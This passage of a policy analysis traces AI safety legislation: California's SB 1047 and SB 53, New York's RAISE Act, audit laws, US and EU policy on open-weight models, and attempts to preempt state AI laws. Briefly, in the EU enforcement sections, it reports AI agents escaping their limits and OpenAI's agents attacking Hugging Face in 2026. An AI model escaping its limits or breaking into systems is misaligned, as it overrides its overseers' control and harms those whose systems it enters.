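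OpenAI and several of California's members of Congress argued that Congress, rather than California, should regulate frontier models. A single national law would be simpler, but Anthropic answered that Congress might not act in time. More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, so Anthropic has been right on this point so far.

The August amendments changed few of these opponents' minds. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Four days later, a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still cited "substantial problems with the underlying construct". The amendments could win over Anthropic because most of its complaints were about particular clauses, but they did little to satisfy opponents who thought a state shouldn't regulate models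 at all.

Anthropic thought Wiener's side had started bargaining too late. In its August letter, it blamed part of the opposition on supporters who "underrated" the drawbacks of burdensome or irrelevant rules until near the end. This explanation is plausible for the pricing rule, which had little to do with catastrophe and gave opponents something useful to criticize. It is less convincing for the members of Congress, who kept objecting after the rule was removed.

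### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave it final approval by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. The bill had fallen five votes short of that in the Assembly, so the veto was effectively final.

His veto message agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom gave three main reasons for rejecting this bill:

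- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could create a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, which makes it possible to check these reasons. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, so a dangerous small model could escape it even more easily. It takes no more account than SB 1047 did of where people use a model. If the first two reasons had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

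He could reply that a flawed threshold matters less in a disclosure law than in one with costly duties. That is reasonable, but then the real issue is the burden on developers. His third reason is more convincing, because he commissioned an expert report and then signed a bill based on it.

Lobbying is an obvious alternative explanation. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had all objected to the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto it. Less than two weeks before his decision, he said publicly that the bill could have a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, which was one of the opponents' main arguments. But the industry supplies much of the state's tax revenue, so he might have worried about it even if no one had lobbied him.

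Party politics probably made the veto easier. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill, as did Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two Democrats who represent Silicon Valley. The Chamber cited both Lofgren and Khanna in its letter. Their opposition meant a Democratic governor could reject the bill without appearing to side with business against his own party. His hopes for national office, which some commentators also cited, are a poor guide to his decision because polls found the bill popular or unpopular depending on how the question was worded.

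Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so a general dislike of AI regulation doesn't explain his veto of SB 1047. The companies most affected by the bill had a lot to lose, and politicians he trusted opposed it. We can't tell from the public record how much each of these mattered, or whether he would have signed a weaker version in 2024.

### From an expert report to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would consult a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed the bill, which made it harder for other opponents to dismiss the group as a front for the safety movement.

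The group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that governments collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. It also supported third-party assessments. The group took no position on any particular bill, but warned that evidence of serious risks had grown since the veto.

Wiener already had another bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the Senate had passed it by 37 votes to none. The bill was easier to support at that stage because it only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, after the experts had reported, Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) finds that the finished law adopts key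 elements of their report.

SB 53 didn't adopt all of them. The July version included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in September. Companies and the public now report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The penalties are small, with a limit of $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company subject to the law's heaviest duties. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost up to $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

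The finished law closely resembles two-thirds of what Anthropic proposed in its July 2024 letter. Developers must publish a plan and tell the truth about it, but they choose most of its contents. The law's 15-day deadline for reporting an ordinary critical incident is also the one Anthropic requested for SB 1047 and didn't get. Others wanted a longer deadline too, so the match doesn't prove that the letter was the source.

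SB 53 left out the third part, liability. Anthropic had proposed that a developer with a poor plan should share responsibility for a catastrophe, and it warned Newsom that disclosure alone would leave companies facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". On liability, the legislature passed a weaker law than Anthropic, one of the regulated companies, had said it would accept.

Some former opponents dropped their public opposition because SB 53 required much less of them, and they already did much of what it required. Wiener also approached the major developers directly and worked with the governor's office, as *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes. Anthropic endorsed the bill near the end of the session. According to The Hill, federal lawmakers had pushed back against SB 1047, while SB 53 had a better reception.

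Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 53. The same report on the signing states that neither did so publicly, while Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* states that both lobbied against it. Both accounts can be true, because companies often criticise a bill in private and say little in public. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or European safety rules as complying with California's. The final law partly met this request by letting the state accept equivalent federal incident reporting. OpenAI never endorsed SB 53 (Fortune, 2025), but it welcomed that route to a common standard.

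The Senate's rejection of the proposed federal freeze on state AI laws may also have helped. The vote came on 1 July 2025, about a week before Wiener added the new duties. Developers then had less reason to hope that Congress would soon make any Californian law irrelevant, so a mild state law would have looked more attractive as protection against a strict one.

The two bills give mixed support to Culpepper's idea that business does best when few people are watching. SB 1047 was one of the most widely reported state bills of 2024, yet industry defeated it. SB 53 attracted less attention and became law, but the companies got most of the terms they wanted, partly in private talks. The attention to SB 1047 also came mainly from people who follow technology, whereas Culpepper's theory is about politicians who fear ordinary voters.

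### New York weakens its bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the New York bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it, and they did so in 2026.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
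| Main companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on release | If the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safety plan | Written and published | Written and published, in terms close to SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
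| Supervision | Existing state offices | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul had first wanted to replace most of the bill with language based on SB 53. Bores and Gounardes kept the shorter reporting deadline and gained a supervisory office, but they lost the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was the bill's closest provision to the core of SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law when Hochul signed it, but both still wanted a federal one.

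New York kept the 72-hour deadline, which suggests that legislators didn't have to accept every concession made in California. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that such a short deadline would distract staff dealing with an emergency. It still supported New York's law, so its objection, even if sincere, evidently wasn't a condition of its support.

It also mattered that California acted first. Once SB 53 existed, Hochul could point to a working law that the industry had accepted, and anyone proposing stricter rules was asking New York to go beyond California. Safety advocates had hoped that a California law would set a minimum for other states, but for at least a few months it worked more like an upper limit in New York.

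### Audits come back

Disclosure is the most durable part of these bills. SB 1047 required a written safety plan and incident reports from the start, as do SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act. The publication requirement became stronger, since SB 1047 as introduced required developers to give their plans to a state office but not to post them online. The shutdown duty disappeared after the veto, as did the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, although the ban returned briefly in New York.

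Audit requirements have had a less predictable history. California legislators strengthened them in SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. Legislators then added audits to a draft of SB 53 and later removed them. Illinois's SB 315 then required yearly audits, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two related bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the organisations in SB 813 "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum.

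Illinois's yearly audit duty creates demand for audits, but it achieves little if developers can choose a friendly auditor with no real expertise. California's standards for auditors address that weakness, but they don't make a reluctant company hire an auditor. A state would probably need both measures for audits to work.

The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor has to check. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether developers were meeting all of their duties, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. Under a disclosure law, an auditor can mostly check whether a company followed its own plan, which would catch a company that skipped tests it had promised but do little about one that promised very few.

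SB 813 returned even though the industry as a whole had not changed its mind. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, while AI safety groups supported it. Its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, linked the signing to news from that week about the dangers of AI agents. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, he also argued that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act.

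McNerney had introduced the bill in 2025, well before the events of September, so they weren't the source of the idea, but they may have made the bill easier to sign. This is roughly the pattern Kingdon described. The experts' report of 2025 had also helped, because in it Newsom's own advisers recommended outside assessment.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed some of these laws

Compromise explains Anthropic's record fairly well. It opposed the July 2024 version of SB 1047, listed its conditions for supporting it, and became cautiously favourable when legislators met about half of them. It then endorsed a narrower bill. Its stated view of the danger changed little over that period. In 2024 it already expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years, and it named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

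OpenAI's position moved further, from arguing in 2024 that the federal government should regulate AI to supporting a state law by December 2025. But the legislation had changed at least as much as the company had. The amended RAISE Act had no release ban, no audits and much smaller penalties than SB 1047, and it closely matched a law that OpenAI already had to follow in California. Similar state laws are cheaper to comply with than different ones, so OpenAI had reason to support the RAISE Act even if it had not become more worried about catastrophe.

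Stigler's strict version of regulatory capture, in which companies seek rules that keep out competitors, fits neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act well, because both laws exempt smaller competitors from the heaviest duties.

Capture can also mean that companies steered legislators towards rules too weak to protect the public. This is more plausible, because the duties that survived are mostly ones the leading developers had already accepted. Yet weak rules alone don't prove capture. Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, had passed the legislature only to be vetoed, and a legislator who expects another veto may reasonably accept a disclosure law instead.

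Anthropic's proposal on liability is also hard to explain as simple regulatory capture. The company asked in writing for a rule that could have cost it a great deal after a disaster. The rule would have applied to its largest rivals too, so the proposal wasn't pure self-sacrifice, but a company that only wanted weak regulation had no reason to suggest it. It does matter that Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which lacked that rule, but it could have done so while still wanting liability. A better test is how hard the company works for liability when a legislator next proposes it.

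## Case study: open-weight release and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from people who publish open-weight models or build on them. Their dispute with safety advocates predates the bill and extends well beyond California. Since 2023, the United States has repeatedly considered limits on open weights but has not imposed a general one, while the European Union has passed a binding law that partly covers open models.

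### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five differences between open and closed models. More people can get an open model, they can adapt it more freely, and they can run it on their own computers. The developer can't withdraw it, and usually can't see what anyone does with it.

These features produce both the benefits and the dangers of open models. A hospital can use an open model without sending patients' records to an AI company, but the company also can't see when a criminal uses one. Researchers can study the model's inner workings and test it with its safeguards off. Anyone can remove those safeguards by fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a new model. People sometimes get around the safeguards on closed models too, but then the developer can fix the weakness or block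 the account.

Limits on who may download weights are hard to enforce. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies soon circulated online. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US government's main study of the subject, cites the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral released that model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to each other, so no single company can take them down.

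Open weights also help competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Outside scrutiny is a good but limited argument for open weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data to trace a model's bias to its source, and developers of open models often keep that data private.

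### Marginal risk

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could get many of the benefits of publishing in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers access. Kapoor and colleagues thought that such warnings usually lacked a proper comparison. They defined marginal risk as the added risk of misuse from an open model, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium but a library book explains it equally well, the marginal risk is close to zero.

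Their method has six steps:

- Specify who might do what with the model.
- Work out the existing risk without open models.
- Work out how well existing defences deal with that risk.
- Show how much the open model adds.
- Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
- State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk of open models.

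This was a fair criticism of the studies, but it is weak evidence that publishing was safe, since the missing comparisons could have come out either way. In the meantime, a government should decide based on which mistake it would rather make. It can't take back a model it wrongly allowed to be released, but it can reverse a mistaken ban a year later, losing a year's research and competition.

Judging one release at a time can also mislead. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a novice has a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task with a search engine, and that four successive open models raise this to 13, 16, 19 and 22 per cent. Each model adds only three points to what was already available, so each looks acceptable, but together they more than double the novice's chance of success. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related objection that a comparison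 on release day misses what users do later by fine-tuning. It proposes agreeing in advance on what would trigger a new comparison.

### Washington asks for evidence

In his executive order of October 2023, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The order did not restrict them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the department that advises the president on communications policy, invited comments in February 2024 and received 332.

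Industry and civil society were often on the same side. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that restrictions would not reduce risk and would make America less competitive, and compared them with past attempts to control encryption. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* describes a joint letter that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, drafted for the consultation. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also defended open models.

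The month after the consultation opened, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said the agency had learned the importance of focusing on marginal risks, according to CDO Magazine. NTIA's report then quoted Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk word for word. This is unusually direct evidence of researchers influencing policy. The lead authors worked at Princeton and Stanford, but their 23 co-authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which all had a stake in open models. The definition is reasonable regardless of who proposed it, but in practice it puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

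In its July 2024 report, NTIA reasoned that restricting a future open model made sense only if the model posed more risk than closed models, other technology, and existing open models. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. NTIA therefore advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option of acting later.

People were using open image generators to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. This was the clearest existing harm, and it had little to do with frontier models. One generator used this way, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had 860 million parameters, far below the 10 billion that NTIA used as the lower limit for its study, so restrictions on the largest models would not have applied to it.

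NTIA also recognized that, under its own advice, evidence of danger might arrive only after someone had published a dangerous model. It proposed using closed models as an early warning, since open models tended to match them within months or years. But it admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The government later did some of this work, including an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in September 2025.

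The US retreat from restricting open-weight models had begun before Trump took office. In January 2025, in one of the Biden administration's last acts on AI, the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by promoting open models, partly so that American models would become the standard abroad, and left decisions about release to developers.

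### The China argument changes direction

When NTIA wrote its report, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. The worry was that China would download them and so get around American controls on chip exports. Two years later, officials worried about Americans downloading Chinese models, which developers in other countries were also using. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten based Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3 and that Singapore's flagship model is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

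The dispute escalated in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that matched the best American ones in several areas. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training its own model on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

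Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which relays an Axios story, reports that the Commerce Department had already circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025. The administration dropped the draft because some officials thought the rules would slow innovation.

AI companies were divided. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed, reportedly pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against the restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Willison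 (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI.

OpenAI's signature is hard to reconcile with the report of its private lobbying. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). But a company can support open models in general and still want Chinese ones restricted. The Times's sources also included industry officials, who may have had a stake in how the lobbying was reported.

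The administration backed off for now. On 4 August it showed leading developers its framework for the voluntary testing that Trump had ordered in June. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its wording.

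Officials then looked for milder ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. They were considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. As of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), though procurement bans were part of the American response.

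### Evidence, lobbying or rivalry

Lack of evidence best explains the July 2024 decision, in which NTIA set out a test, found that existing research didn't meet it, and left open the option of restriction. It is a poor explanation for the later decisions. By NTIA's reasoning, the hacking ability of Mythos, a closed model, was an early warning about open models. The White House responded by arranging to test closed models and exempting American open ones. But if dangerous cyber abilities justify up to a month of testing for a closed model, which its developer can still switch off, they justify at least as much for an open model, which nobody can recall.

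Lobbying fits the events of July 2026 better. Reports of a possible ban appeared around 20 July, the letter followed four days later, and the administration gave way soon afterwards. But companies reportedly lobbied on both sides, so the result shows which companies won, not that industry as a whole controlled the decision. Trump would have had a reason to wait even without the letter, because China's leader, Xi Jinping, was due to visit in September. Industry officials didn't expect tough measures before then.

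Rivalry with China comes up at every stage, but it is a poor predictor of policy. It was used to argue against publishing American weights in 2024, for publishing them in 2025, and for banning Chinese ones in 2026. It explains why officials came to classify open models more by country of origin than by danger. Thin evidence probably prevented restrictions in 2024, and by the time the evidence was stronger, many companies depended on open models and the government had made them part of its China policy.

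### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI according to how it was used, and a model that people could use for almost anything didn't fit. National governments started drafting provisions on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they left most of the detail for later. After ChatGPT, the European Parliament went much further, voting in June 2023 for duties on all foundation models, including open ones. "Foundation models" was its term for roughly what others called general-purpose models.

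The final talks nearly broke down over the regulation of foundation models. At a Council working group meeting on 9 November 2023, some governments opposed any such regulation, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes the opposition as a sudden U-turn by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies. On 18 November the three governments circulated a paper asking for codes of conduct instead of rules in the law (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that they wanted no sanctions to apply at first.

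This argument was reasonable for a narrow tool but weak for a general-purpose model. A flaw in such a model reaches every product built on it, and the small companies building those products can't easily test for it or fix it. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law. Verfassungsblog (2023) called the three governments' plan "regulation-washing".

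On 8 December the negotiators settled on two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models for dangerous weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Commission can extend these additional duties to a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that they shouldn't apply.

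Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against regulating foundation models. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O led its lobbying, while the German government championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch (Fortune, 2023). American companies had also lobbied to weaken the law throughout, according to TIME. The law has binding duties and fines, so the three governments lost on their main demand, but they seem to have won some smaller ones. Probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded the threshold for the stricter duties at the time, so neither European company faced them. A voluntary code became the easiest way to comply. The Commission also couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until a year after their duties began, which looks like having no sanctions at first.

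Neither these similarities nor the news-coding study that covers the talks proves that the companies caused the changes. France and Germany wanted successful AI companies of their own, with or without lobbying. But the talk of openness had a commercial interest behind it. About eleven weeks after the deal, Mistral released its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

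### Where the open-source exemption stops

The Act excuses developers of qualifying open models from preparing technical documents for the authorities and information for companies that build products on the model. Foreign developers of such models also don't need to appoint a representative in the EU. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory, as Arab48 (2026) notes. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

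A model with published weights qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely and the developer doesn't charge for it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that impose extra conditions on companies with very many users. Meta's Llama licences impose such conditions, so the best-known American open models probably don't qualify.

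The threshold produces some odd results. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six, the usual estimate of training compute, gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, on top of V3 with little extra computation. The Act puts such a model in the lighter category unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

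Modified copies of open models are as difficult for the EU to regulate as they were for the drafters of SB 1047. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than it takes to remove the model's safeguards.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet them. Thirteen experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups, and nearly 1,000 people took part. The experts published the first draft in November 2024 and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those with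 systemic risk.

The drafts differed on whether developers had to assess present harms as well as catastrophic risks. Early drafts required them to assess large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the law. The final code requires every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, which partly addresses the critics' objections.

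Under the code, developers should also use outside evaluators, but they can do without them if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified people. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them good opportunities to ask for exceptions like these. As Culpepper would predict, business had more room to influence a technical code than a widely reported vote. But without a record of who requested each change, the drafts don't show how much influence business had.

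OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act, since the code is only one way to show compliance.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The Commission publicly refused. That November, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the high-risk duties, saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties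 were due to start.

| Rule | Original start | After the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties and impose fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
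| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The ban took effect on schedule, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). The Omnibus therefore did not delay the whole AI Act, and it was not purely deregulatory.

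### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it was adding 38 staff (KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked recipients, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

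These requests are legally binding but don't imply that anyone has broken the law. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German site Heise, reports that the requests followed the incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits, and that the Commission was building secure environments for its own tests.

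Members of the public can't use the AI Office's general complaints tool to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its developer, and employees and contractors can report anonymously. The AI Office will therefore depend heavily on insiders and on what developers tell it.

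The law didn't prevent the break-ins of summer 2026, although some of its duties had applied for almost a year and both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the safety chapter. This counts against the law only to a limited extent, because the Commission couldn't yet impose fines when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. How the AI Office handles the next serious breach will be a fairer test.

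### What the statute protected

The EU's duties for general-purpose models survived lobbying by European companies, hostility from the Trump administration and a general turn towards deregulation, partly because of their legal form. Biden's reporting duty ended in a day because the president could end it alone. To stop the EU's duties, opponents needed a proposal from the Commission and then the approval of both Parliament and the member governments, all before a fixed date.

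The high-risk duties were in the same statute as the rules for general-purpose models, yet opponents got them delayed in about eight months. Something besides the legal form must have protected the general-purpose rules. Those rules already applied, and most leading developers had signed a code and adapted to it. They also mainly affected a few companies, most of them American, whereas the high-risk duties threatened costs for thousands of European businesses. Those businesses also had a good argument for delay because the standards for the high-risk duties were missing. A statute seems to protect a rule best once the rule is in force and the companies with most to lose have little influence over the legislature.

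The American approach can be faster. Export controls took Fable off the market in June 2026, while the Commission's first formal step, in August, was to ask questions. Export controls are less useful against an open model because they work only at certain chokepoints once the weights are public, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The Commission's power to recall models has much the same limit.

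## Case study: the attempt to override state AI laws

Companies that dislike state AI rules have to fight them state by state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 that became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. A single federal statute could override all of them, so opponents of state rules sought one.

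Since May 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them through both chambers of Congress, the White House, the courts and a federal agency. This looks like venue shopping, so the case can test Baumgartner and Jones's claim that a change of venue can reverse a policy dramatically.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans first tried to override state AI laws by putting a moratorium in Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which passed the House by a single vote in May 2025. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category included software that scores job applicants or tenants, so the moratorium would have covered far more than frontier models.

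A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but senators can strike out anything that has little to do with federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Democrats argued that the wording also endangered the states' shares of an existing $42 billion broadband programme.

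The opposition was unusually broad. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports objections from state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed one letter, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Child-safety groups worried about losing laws on chatbots and AI-generated sexual images. Populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon distrusted the technology companies. AI safety groups also objected, but they were a small part of this coalition, and most of their allies were concerned with other laws.

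Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the House bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. That fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics.

Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. On 29 June they agreed on a five-year pause that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics pointed out that a company could claim almost any law imposed such a burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

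The count greatly overstates how far senators agreed. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, it looked certain to lose, and senators who still wanted preemption had nothing to gain by going on record against their own governors and child-safety groups. They also had a budget bill to finish. The vote shows that this moratorium had become a liability, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

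### Routes around the Senate vote

Less than five months later, House majority leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders wanted the annual defence bill to include a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, warning that China would otherwise "easily catch us". Legislators often attach unrelated proposals to the defence bill because Congress nearly always passes it. This attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The White House had not waited for the result. Quinlan reported on 19 November that a draft executive order was already circulating, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

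| Route | What it would do | Legal limit | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
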